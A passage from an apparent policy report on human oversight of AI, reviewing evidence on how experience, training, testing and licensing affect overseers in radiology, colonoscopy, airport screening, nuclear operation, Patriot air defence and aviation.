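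People who doubt the value of experience often cite *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 140 radiologists estimated the probability of 15 conditions from chest X-rays, with and without AI. The effect of AI on a radiologist's average error ranged from a 1.4-point reduction to a 1.3-point increase on a 100-point scale. Years of experience, specialist training in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit. When the researchers combined all three factors to predict who would gain more, those radiologists improved by 0.07 points and the rest by 0.09.

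However, Yu and colleagues' result does not contradict the mammography experiment, because they measured the overall benefit of AI, which combines cases where it was right with cases where it was wrong. An experienced radiologist may gain less from good advice, because she already knows the answer, and lose less from bad advice. Her overall benefit could then be the same as a beginner's even though she would make a much better overseer. The study also divided radiologists at six years of experience, so it put someone with seven years in the same group as someone with thirty.

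Several reviews, including *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, report that less experienced readers gain the most from AI. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found the same tendency, although many of the studies it compared had only one reader at some levels of experience. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, a study of 42 orthopaedic doctors, found no significant difference by seniority but may have been too small to detect one. If beginners do gain more, that is a reason to give them AI, but it does not show whether they would notice when the AI is wrong.

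There is less evidence from public services. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines workers who screened calls to a child-abuse hotline with the help of a computer-generated risk score. A real technical fault had made some of the scores wrong, and the workers were less likely to follow those scores, even though overriding a score could require a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with what the caller had told them, whereas a radiologist usually examines the same image as the AI. Experience may be more useful to an overseer who has information that the system lacks.

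Some overreliance on AI may have little to do with the advice coming from a machine. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's. Sánchez describes a similar result in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

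Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians resisted AI explanations better than laypeople did, but deferred to the AI noticeably more if they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. A hospital that hires experienced doctors but shows them the AI's answer first may lose part of the benefit of their experience.

### Training people about AI

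Since experience gives only partial protection, many people propose teaching overseers how AI fails, an idea also found in the AI literacy provision of the EU's AI Act. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received its normal recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

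Trained doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice on three of the six cases. They also named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1%. These scores average all six cases, so they understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with good advice, it was right on about 62% of the other three. On that assumption, the doctors often overcame bad advice, but they were right nearly 30 percentage points less often than those given good advice.

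The trial does not show that the training failed. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Untrained doctors might have been right on 40% of the flawed cases, or on the same 62%. The overall scores also do not show whether the course made doctors reject more good advice, and a single session cannot show how long any benefit would last. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial with 60 doctors, all of whom were also trained first, so it cannot isolate the effect of training either.

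Experiments on simple warnings have had better comparison groups, but their participants were not experts. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of computer-aided detection aids cancer detection*, had people search mammograms with software that was sometimes wrong. Wrong prompts led people to miss more cancers and raise more false alarms. In the first experiment, people who heard about the software's drawbacks relied on it as heavily as people who heard about its benefits. A stronger warning, with clearer instructions, reduced overreliance in two further experiments, including one in which cancers were rarer. Because people used the software straight after the warning, the experiments could not show whether the effect would last through months of routine work.

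Experiencing a machine's mistakes in training seems to work better than only hearing about them. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with a program that diagnosed faults. During training, half of them experienced wrong diagnoses, while the others learned only that wrong diagnoses could occur. The first group later checked the program's advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. This is encouraging, but people who check more do not necessarily catch more errors, and the study was too small to show reliably whether fewer people would follow a wrong diagnosis. It also did not measure false alarms in a way that would show whether people had become too suspicious.

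In the mammography experiment, by contrast, researchers presented the first ten suggestions as a training set. All ten were correct, and many radiologists then followed wrong suggestions. Vendors' demonstrations could easily have the same effect if they mostly show a system succeeding. The radiologists in Yu and colleagues' study also had some training and saw examples of the AI's predictions before they began, but inaccurate predictions still made them less accurate.

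Training may also help people reject wrong advice without helping them notice problems the AI fails to flag, as happened with Skitka's students. A course on questioning the AI's answers may do little for a radiologist looking at a scan the AI left unmarked, unless it also teaches her to search the scan before she looks at the AI's marks.

A little knowledge of AI may even be harmful. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task in a national security context. People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, which then levelled off among people with the most. The participants were ordinary adults rather than intelligence analysts, and the researchers did not assign their knowledge of AI, so enthusiasm for technology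 could explain both the knowledge and the trust. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a short introductory course is harmless.

To find out what a course achieves, researchers would need to assign some experts to take it and others not to, give both groups a mix of right and wrong advice, and test them again months later. This experiment would cost little compared with training every overseer in a health system.

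### Whether AI wears down the expertise it needs

Experience is useful only while people keep the skills it gave them. Casner's airline pilots had become worst at the tasks their computers normally did, and the same could happen to doctors. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for growths with a camera while AI software marks possible ones on the screen.

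In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and worked at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI software and used it on some days but not others. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the software arrived to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after.

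Doctors call this figure the adenoma detection rate. Unlike an overseer's detection rate, it measures the share of patients in whom doctors find an adenoma, not the share of adenomas they find. It can therefore fall because doctors miss more adenomas or because fewer patients have them. The patients did change after Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022. The suspension freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients examined without AI were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for every way in which patients from a waiting list might differ.

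Two other details make a loss of skill alone a less convincing explanation. During the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI, which is also below the earlier rate without it. A change in patients would lower the later rates both with and without AI. The five women among the doctors also account for about two-thirds of the decline. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. Since there is no obvious reason for AI to affect women's skills more, something particular to a few doctors or clinics may have caused much of the fall.

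Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study by Budzyń and colleagues did not record how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. Budzyń and colleagues described the work as a way to generate hypotheses when they replied to letters about it.

In one of those letters, which has the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from "skill reallocation", in which people practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and focus on other parts of the job. They consider this harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend regular work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. However, overseers often need the skill a tool has taken over in order to check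 its output.

Two longer studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI assistance. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

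| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. That range allows for a modest loss of skill, but not one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. However, the two studies used different measures, and the Norwegian one would not detect a decline in finding polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. For the less experienced doctors, ordinary learning could have hidden a loss, since their colonoscopies in the first and last phases were nearly a year and a half apart on average.

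Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. A Japanese study makes this explanation less likely. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors for three years at a hospital with AI in half of its examination rooms, so they too alternated between working with and without it. Their unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who had found many adenomas before AI kept improving, while those who had found fewer showed no significant change. Over three years, however, other improvements could have masked a loss of skill, and *Reply to Henry and East*, from the same researchers, acknowledges that the matched groups of patients probably still differed.

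The evidence that experienced doctors lose skill quickly is therefore weak, and a large, general effect now looks unlikely in colonoscopy. None of these studies followed people who had used AI for a decade or trained with it from the start. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes losing a skill from "never-skilling", in which someone never develops it because the AI does the work that would have taught them. An experience requirement could miss this problem. A radiologist who has read 10,000 scans with AI may have less independent skill than one who has read 5,000 without it, but a rule based on the number of scans would rank the first radiologist higher.

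### Overseeing a system that is better than the expert

It is no longer safe to assume that experts can correct an AI system's mistakes, although so far they have usually been skilled enough to do so. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports a study in *Science* that compared the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which they had to ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

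These averages do not show how well the physicians would catch the system's errors. In 100 of the very hard cases, the system would be wrong on 17 and a physician would be right on 36. Those 36 could include all 17 of the system's errors or none of them. Physicians could be valuable overseers despite being much less accurate overall if they tend to be right where the system is wrong, but their review would add little if both fail on the same cases. The physicians also solved the cases themselves, which is a different task from checking a proposed diagnosis.

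If the overseer knew the right answer to 36% of the cases the system gets wrong, the same as her overall average, she could correct about 6 of the 17 errors. But if she replaced the system's answer whenever she disagreed with it, she would lose most of its correct answers and end up with her own score of 36%. To be useful, she has to know when to trust her own judgement over the system's.

When a system is usually right, an overseer who changes even a small share of its correct answers can add more errors than she removes. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *k* the share of its errors that the overseer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct answers that she replaces with wrong ones. She reduces total errors only if *f* is less than *k*(1 − *a*)/*a*. If *a* is 83% and *k* is 36%, that limit is 7.4%. If the system's accuracy rises to 95% and *k* stays at 36%, the limit falls to 1.9%. This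 calculation treats all errors as equally serious, so an overseer who gets several minor diagnoses wrong but catches one fatal mistake could still be useful.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do harm when the AI was more accurate. Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies reached a similar conclusion. The magazine also describes research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to override advice even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own judgement. It reports that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. Experience could therefore raise an overseer's false alarm rate as well as her detection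 rate, although it did not do so in the mammography experiment.

An older trial shows how much accuracy experts can lose by not using good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had physicians work through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. According to Sánchez's review, the 50 physicians scored a median of 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This was not strictly a test of oversight, because the physicians could ask the model anything and were not reviewing its finished answers. Still, access to a more accurate system was not enough for them to match it.

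Sánchez suggests that AI helps more when people can check its output easily. A radiologist can look at a marked spot in seconds, while checking a diagnosis may take as much reasoning as making one. This would fit the results of a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. However, no group in that trial relied on the AI alone, so the trial did not measure how much the radiologists added to the AI's work.

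An overseer can also be useful without knowing the right answer. If a proposed diagnosis does not fit a symptom the patient mentioned in the corridor, a doctor can order another test or ask a specialist. The hotline workers may have recognised wrong scores by noticing that they conflicted with other information. Domain competence is probably most valuable when the expert has information that the system lacks, or when a decision depends on what a patient wants.

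Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding goals for oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving better results together than either person or machine could alone. A doctor who is less accurate than the system may still be fully able to take over when it stops working. Her unaided skill matters for that role, and a test with the AI switched off would measure it. The same test would be a much weaker measure of whether she can spot the system's rare wrong answers while it is running.

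Even the best clinicians cannot detect some AI errors. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez recounts that when researchers examined its record across 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one alert at a time cannot calculate those figures. A hospital needs someone to compare the system's alerts with patients' later outcomes, which requires training in data and statistics more than clinical experience.

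## What records show in other fields that license people who watch machines or images

Governments have long set qualification rules for people whose work resembles AI oversight, such as radiologists who screen for breast cancer and nuclear reactor operators. The quality of the records varies widely between these jobs. Cancers that a radiologist misses usually come to light eventually, so researchers can calculate the radiologist's detection and false alarm rates. They can't do this for a reactor crew that may never face a real emergency.

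Economists who study licensing usually compare places or periods with stricter and looser rules. A 2015 White House report on occupational licensing reviewed 12 studies of quality, and stricter rules went with better quality in only two. Kleiner and Kudrle (2000) looked at the teeth of new US Air Force recruits. Recruits from states that made it harder to become a dentist had no better dental health, although dentists in those states charged more.

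Early American midwifery laws had better results. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) found that maternal deaths fell by roughly 7% when states began to license midwives in the early twentieth century. Many midwives then had no formal training, so even a basic requirement could change how they worked or keep the worst out. A clerk assigned to check an AI system without any preparation may be in a similar position to those midwives, unlike a radiologist, who has years of training before any rule about AI applies to her.

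Licensing studies mostly measure the average quality of a whole service, which depends on many things besides the skill of the people who provide it. Mammography offers more direct evidence.

### Counting mammograms

In the United States, a doctor must have read at least 240 mammograms under supervision within six months before reading them independently. After that, she must read at least 960 every 24 months, an average of 40 a month, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

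The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates mammography under a 1992 law, defended its numerical experience requirement for radiologists in *Quality Standards and Certification Requirements for Mammography Facilities; Personnel Requirements* (1996). One member of the public had asked for "something besides an artificial number" to tell whether a radiologist was any good. The FDA accepted that numbers could not guarantee competence but considered a minimum amount of experience necessary. Another commenter wanted doctors to pass a test of reading mammograms when they qualified and at intervals afterwards. The FDA's advisory committee discussed this but did not recommend it, and the agency said there was too little data on how well doctors read mammograms to know whether they needed testing. This reasoning is partly circular, since a test would have been one of the easiest ways to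 get the data.

Rural clinics objected that they did not see enough patients to meet the standard. The FDA refused to lower it for them, but it let doctors count mammograms they read at other clinics or as a second reader. It also rejected a request to cap the number of mammograms a doctor could read, because it saw no evidence for a cap.

A doctor who reads only the minimum number of mammograms gets little practice at finding cancer. If five women in every 1,000 have it, she will see two or three cancers a year on average, with about a 9% chance of seeing none in a given year (e^−2.4). If she catches 85% of them, she will miss one about every three years and may never hear about it. The National Academies' 2005 report to Congress, *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards*, warns that one year's results at this volume are too sparse to give a reliable detection rate. The same would be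 true of an AI overseer who reviews hundreds of outputs from a system that is seldom wrong.

The largest American study of whether radiologists who read more mammograms are more accurate followed 120 radiologists who read 783,965 screening mammograms between 2002 and 2006. Diana Buist and colleagues compared the number of mammograms each radiologist read in one year with their performance in the next. On average, the radiologists caught 85.2% of cancers and wrongly called back 9.1% of women without cancer. Those who read more did not catch a significantly larger share of cancers, but those who read the fewest had significantly more false alarms (p = 0.015 for screening mammograms and 0.008 for all mammograms).

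This looks like a difference in skill, not just in how readily radiologists suspect cancer. But the study cannot show that reading more mammograms made anyone better, because skilled radiologists may choose to read more of them.

The American minimum of 480 mammograms a year also appears too low to gain most of the benefit of higher reading volumes. Group Health Research Institute's *Time to raise how many mammograms radiologists must read?* (2011) reports Buist's estimate that a minimum of 1,000 screening mammograms a year would spare more than 71,000 women a year an unnecessary follow-up. With a minimum of 1,500, the figure would be more than 117,000. But 38% of the radiologists in the study read fewer than 1,500 a year, and if many of them gave up the work, some women would find it harder to get screened. The study provides little evidence on whether reading 480 a year is better than reading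 100, because the law already kept radiologists with such low volumes out of the sample.

Rosenberg notes in an editorial on a large Norwegian study that other countries set much higher minimums. *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists’ preferences* reports that radiologists in the Norwegian study did best when they read between 4,000 and 10,000 mammograms a year. Above 10,000, they caught a smaller share of cancers, perhaps because they were tired or rushed. In 1996, the FDA had seen no evidence for an upper limit, but there is now some.

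| | Mammograms a year |
|---|---|
| US minimum | 480 |
| Higher minimums that Buist and colleagues simulated | 1,000 or 1,500 |
| Australian minimum | 2,000 |
| Required or recommended in European screening programmes | 3,000–5,000 |
| Range with the best performance in Norway | 4,000–10,000 |

Mammography programmes in Europe and Canada have fewer false alarms than American ones and find cancer at similar rates. Their higher minimum reading volumes may help explain this, but so may many other differences between the programmes. Buist's *US and International Variation in Volume and Performance Measures* lists several, including double reading (in which two people read each mammogram), central reading units, different legal risks and systematic review of doctors who underperform.

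Within countries, the results conflict. *A machine learning model based on readers’ characteristics to predict their performances* cites eight studies that found no link between the number of mammograms people read and the share of cancers they caught, five that found a positive link, and one that found a curved relationship. The effect of volume is probably real but modest. Buist concluded that volume explained little of the variation between American radiologists.

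### What the radiologists were reading

In Buist's work, the mix of mammograms radiologists read mattered more than the number. Besides screening mammograms, radiologists read diagnostic ones, which are used to investigate a symptom or a suspicious screening result. Those who concentrated on screening caught a significantly smaller share of cancers (p = 0.023) but also raised fewer false alarms. This suggests that they were less inclined to suspect cancer, not necessarily that they were less skilled. Radiologists whose work was at least one-fifth diagnostic had the highest cancer detection rate, which is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened.

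Feedback is one possible explanation. A radiologist who follows up a suspicious mark learns within days whether it was cancer, while one who only screens may never find out. Buist and colleagues later looked at how often radiologists followed up women they had called back themselves. Those who did so more often found more cancers per 1,000 women, and Buist suggested adding a minimum number of such cases to the rule. But a radiologist who calls back more women has more of her own cases to follow up, and will probably find more cancers even if she learns nothing from them, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of feedback by an unknown amount.

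In 1998, the American health organisation Kaiser Permanente Colorado reorganised its mammography service so that radiologists read large numbers of mammograms in one place, took specialised training, tested themselves three times a year and received feedback on their results. According to the National Academies report, within a few years they were catching a larger share of cancers without calling back more women. This is unusually good evidence that their skill improved, because it covers both missed cancers and false alarms. It cannot show which changes were responsible, and the reading minimum was only one of them.

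American rules require clinics to track what happened to women with suspicious mammograms, but not to calculate any particular measure of performance or act on the results. Inspectors check only that the records exist and that someone has reviewed them. The National Academies report found this inadequate for measuring or improving how well doctors read mammograms. An agency that required AI deployers to log their overseers' decisions could easily end up with records that are similarly inadequate for judging how well the overseers work.

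The evidence for courses is weaker. After a course of three or four days, one group of 12 radiologists found 40% more cancers from only 6.5% more mammograms. However, most of them had never taken such a course before, and radiologists can find more cancers just by being more suspicious. Another 23 radiologists who took a one-day course in the 2000s improved only modestly.

### Testing readers with known cases

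The screening programme in British Columbia has used a proficiency test to decide who may read mammograms. Candidates read about 100 cases, of which a third to a half contain cancer or a lesion that could become cancer. The test directly measures how often they detect these cases and how often they raise false alarms, and they must reach a minimum score on both. They must also find every obvious cancer. If someone who already works in the programme fails, an approved radiologist also reads all of their cases until they pass.

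Britain uses a similar scheme called PERFORMS for training and quality control. In the early 2000s, each reader received two sets of 60 cases a year and a confidential report showing which types of cancer she tended to miss. All readers in the national screening programme now take part.

Experienced readers do better on PERFORMS than new ones. *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers on the PERFORMS scheme* (Chen, 2016) compared 59 newcomers with 726 established readers on the same difficult cases. The newcomers correctly called back 72.9% of women with cancer, and the established readers 85.9%. According to the summary, the newcomers were also worse at clearing healthy women, but its figures show them as slightly better (85.9% against 83.6%). The newcomers' d′, which measures how well they distinguished women with cancer from healthy women, was lower by about 0.4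 if those figures are right, or 0.6 if they were swapped.

Regular practice also seems to help. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* reports on 28 radiologists who read the same 200 mammograms. The 21 who routinely read mammograms caught 85% of cancers, and the other seven caught 84%. The routine readers wrongly flagged 34% of healthy women, compared with 44% for the others, which matches Buist's finding that volume mainly affects false alarms. But individuals differed much more, with detection ranging from 63% to 97% in both groups, so a rule that admitted only routine readers would have admitted someone who missed more than a third of the cancers.

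The 2005 National Academies report advised against requiring such tests in the United States. Nobody had shown that the tests improved doctors' work with real patients, and the available American test had fewer than 30 cases, most of them with cancer. People who know that a test is full of cancers will flag more cases than they would in a clinic.

English researchers have since compared the test scores of 452 mammography readers with their real results (Chen, James and colleagues, 2020, *Relationship Between Mammography Readers Real-life Performance and Performance in a Test set*). Readers with unusually poor test scores found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in their real work, while the others found 7.9. The test therefore identifies a group that misses seven more cancers for every 10,000 women.

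The test is much less informative about any one reader. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) found a correlation of 0.19 between overall test score and real cancer detection rate, so the scores accounted for less than 4% of the variation in detection rate between readers. The scores had no significant link with how many women a reader called back. The 2020 paper did find a link for call-backs, but it compared them with the matching part of the test instead of the overall score.

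Some of this weakness comes from chance variation in the real-life records. A reader who sees 5,000 women a year will find about 118 cancers in three years, and chance will typically move that number up or down by about 11. This variation is proportionally about as large as the gap between the poor scorers and everyone else, so even a perfect test of skill would correlate only moderately with real results. A test set can also reveal a serious problem far sooner than a clinical record, because it can contain as many cancers as a low-volume American radiologist sees in ten years.

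Tests can find problems among people who already meet the formal requirements. *Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme* (Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues, 2025) reports test results for readers in an international screening trial. Of these readers, 2.7% had extremely low cancer detection and 1.8% were extremely poor at clearing healthy women, though some may belong to both groups.

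It is less clear whether taking the tests makes people better at the job. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* followed 41 readers before and after the year they first used test sets. The readers whose detection rates in real screening rose most tended to score high on catching cancers in the test (a correlation of 0.69) but low on clearing healthy cases (−0.53). The study had no comparison group and no figures on false alarms in real screening, so it cannot show whether these readers had become more skilled or just more willing to call women back.

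### Planted threats in airport luggage

Airport security tests screeners while they work, with much less warning than a radiologist gets before a test. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's real bag. The screener does not know which bags will have one. After she responds, the system displays a message that the threat was fictional and records whether she caught it.

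The method measures each screener's detection rate during ordinary work, gives her feedback that real threats are too rare to provide, and makes her see targets more often. People who almost never see a target become more likely to miss one. Many European airports retrain screeners whose scores are too low and do not let them return to screening until they pass an image test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes a similar rule in the United States, where managers check the scores monthly.

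The scores tend to be high. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average of 88% at one European airport. Fifty-one of the airport's screeners also rated how realistic 600 of the images looked. They judged that 24% had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, and that 26% showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. About a third had at least one of these problems. The share was 65% when the machine had added the threat to loose items in a tray and 8% when it had added it to a bag.

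If screeners recognise fictional threats because they look odd, their scores will exaggerate how well they would find real ones. The effect at this airport was probably limited, because even if the screeners had caught every unrealistic image, they would still have caught about 82% of the others.

A more basic problem is that the scores record only the detection rate, which a screener can raise by sending more bags for a hand search. Managers could fix this by also recording how often each screener stops harmless bags.

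No study has established how well the scores predict whether screeners will detect real attacks, since real attacks are very rare and nobody records the weapons that screeners miss. The nearest substitute is covert testing, in which officials try to smuggle weapons through a checkpoint. In 2015, a leak revealed that undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. Those teams knew the system's weaknesses, and some of their attempts tested body scanners and searches instead of X-ray images, so the result is not comparable with the European 88%. But it suggests that security can be poor overall even when screeners score well on one planted task.

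This is probably the most useful model that any of these fields offers for AI oversight. A hospital or benefits office could insert outputs it knows are wrong into an overseer's normal work and count how many she catches. It would have to make the planted errors resemble the system's real ones and withdraw each one before it harmed anyone.

### Reactor operators and the argument over degrees

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the people who run a reactor's controls, and its rules combine nearly every kind of requirement. Candidates must have experience and complete a long training course. They must then score at least 80% on a written examination and take an operating test, partly in a control room simulator. Examiners simulate equipment and instrument failures and grade how well candidates diagnose the problem, follow procedures and communicate.

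A licence lasts six years, but operators must pass an operating test every year and a written examination every two. An operator who works fewer than seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the control room in a quarter must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before returning to duty.

Much of this system dates from the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor began to lose cooling water. A control room light showed only that a signal to close had gone to the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Emergency pumps started automatically, as they should have, but the operators overrode them and cut the flow back because one gauge led them to think there was too much water. About half of the reactor's core melted as a result.

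The operators were licensed. John Kemeny's presidential commission on the accident found that the plant's training met the NRC's standards and that its candidates had scored above the national average on the licensing exams. But neither the training nor the simulator had prepared them for this kind of leak. Operators at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, had made a similar mistake with a stuck valve in 1977, but the crew at Three Mile Island had not received the warning. A proficiency test is only as good as the list of failures it covers, so new kinds of failure have to be added as they occur.

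After the accident, the NRC required each shift to have a technical adviser with a degree in science or engineering, or equivalent training. In the 1980s, it considered requiring degrees for senior operators too. Supporters thought that people who understood the physics would cope better when a situation did not match any procedure. Opponents replied that the rule would stop experienced operators from being promoted and drive some of them out, and that people with degrees might not stay long in shift work. Neither side had strong evidence about whether crews with more graduates handled emergencies better.

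The NRC dropped the proposal in 1989 and issued a policy statement that encouraged, but did not require, companies to help operators earn degrees. The decision was reasonable given what the agency knew, since it could predict the loss of experience fairly well but not the benefit. The decision also kept engineering knowledge in the control room through the adviser, without requiring everyone to have it.

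No good study has measured the outcomes of the licensing system as a whole. American reactors have had no accident on the scale of Three Mile Island since the reforms, but companies also improved their equipment, procedures and control rooms. As with the fall in airline deaths after 2010, it is hard to tell how much licensing contributed.

In October 2024, the NRC proposed a new category of operator for newer reactor designs whose safety would not depend on anyone's actions. The plant's owner would train and test these operators under an NRC-approved programme, and the NRC would no longer examine and license each person. The proposal ties qualification requirements to how much harm a person can cause or prevent, which is more sensible than tying them to how advanced the machine is, but it depends heavily on the claim that the reactor is safe without their intervention. In May 2025, an executive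 order required the NRC to overhaul its regulations within 18 months, so the rules for operators are likely to keep changing.

### Patriot crews in 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can fire at them automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23, the system misclassified a British Tornado as a missile aimed at its radar, and the crew fired, killing both airmen. On April 2, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

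The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found several causes. The aircraft's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed, and the Patriot battery lacked communications that would have given it a fuller picture. The crew had about a minute to decide. They were fully trained, but their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms, and had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

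*Army of None* (2018), by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, gives more detail. The officer in charge of the crew that shot down the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. In the second case, a commander ordered the launchers made ready but did not intend them to fire, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as they were ready. Like the pilots of Asiana 214, the people in charge misunderstood what the automation would do in that mode.

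John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot missile system since its early years, studied the shootdowns for the Army. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that the Army had automated the system without working out what skills its human supervisors would need. Tests had already shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army did not fully fix the problem or make sure that crews understood it. Crews practised set drills, which made them fast at operating the system but gave them little experience of questioning it.

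Hawley wanted longer and harder training that included realistic scenarios in which the system could be wrong, and a personnel policy that kept experienced people with the Patriot instead of rotating them through. His argument is consistent with the experiments in which people who had seen a machine fail during training checked it more carefully afterwards. Simply requiring a number of hours of experience would differ from his proposal, because a thousand hours at a Patriot radar in peacetime would include very few misclassified aircraft.

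The shootdowns are weak evidence of how much crews would benefit from better training. US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion, and in the other nine, crews from the same training system successfully defended against ballistic missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in range of dozens of Patriot units, so even a very rare mistake was likely to happen somewhere. A more experienced lieutenant might have held fire on March 23, or might have made the same choice with a minute to decide and a missile apparently on its way. No one has published a comparison of how novice and expert crews respond to the same false tracks, although the Army could run one in a simulator.

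## Who fought over the hours rule, and what it did to pay and supply

The FAA identified no reduction in accidents from the 1,500-hour rule, and airlines' training records provide little support for it. Congress has still kept the rule in every law renewing the FAA's powers since 2013. Pilots' unions and the families of those who died on flight 3407 have defended it each time, mainly against the regional airlines, which hire most new first officers. Both the unions and the airlines have money at stake, but their arguments should be considered before their motives.

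### The argument for experience

The unions believe that pilots develop judgement by flying real aircraft and living with the consequences of their decisions. Werfelman's *Bending the 1,500-Hour Rule?* reports that in 2022 a Teamsters union for 2,500 pilots at five regional airlines told the FAA that academic training could not replace 750 hours in command of an aircraft. Even in a small airplane, the pilot in command may have to decide alone whether to turn back from bad weather. The rule also sets minimums for particular kinds of experience, which Perkinson lists as 500 hours of cross-country flying, 250 in command, 100 at night and 75 on instruments. But a pilot can log the instrument hours in clear weather by wearing a hood that hides the view outside.

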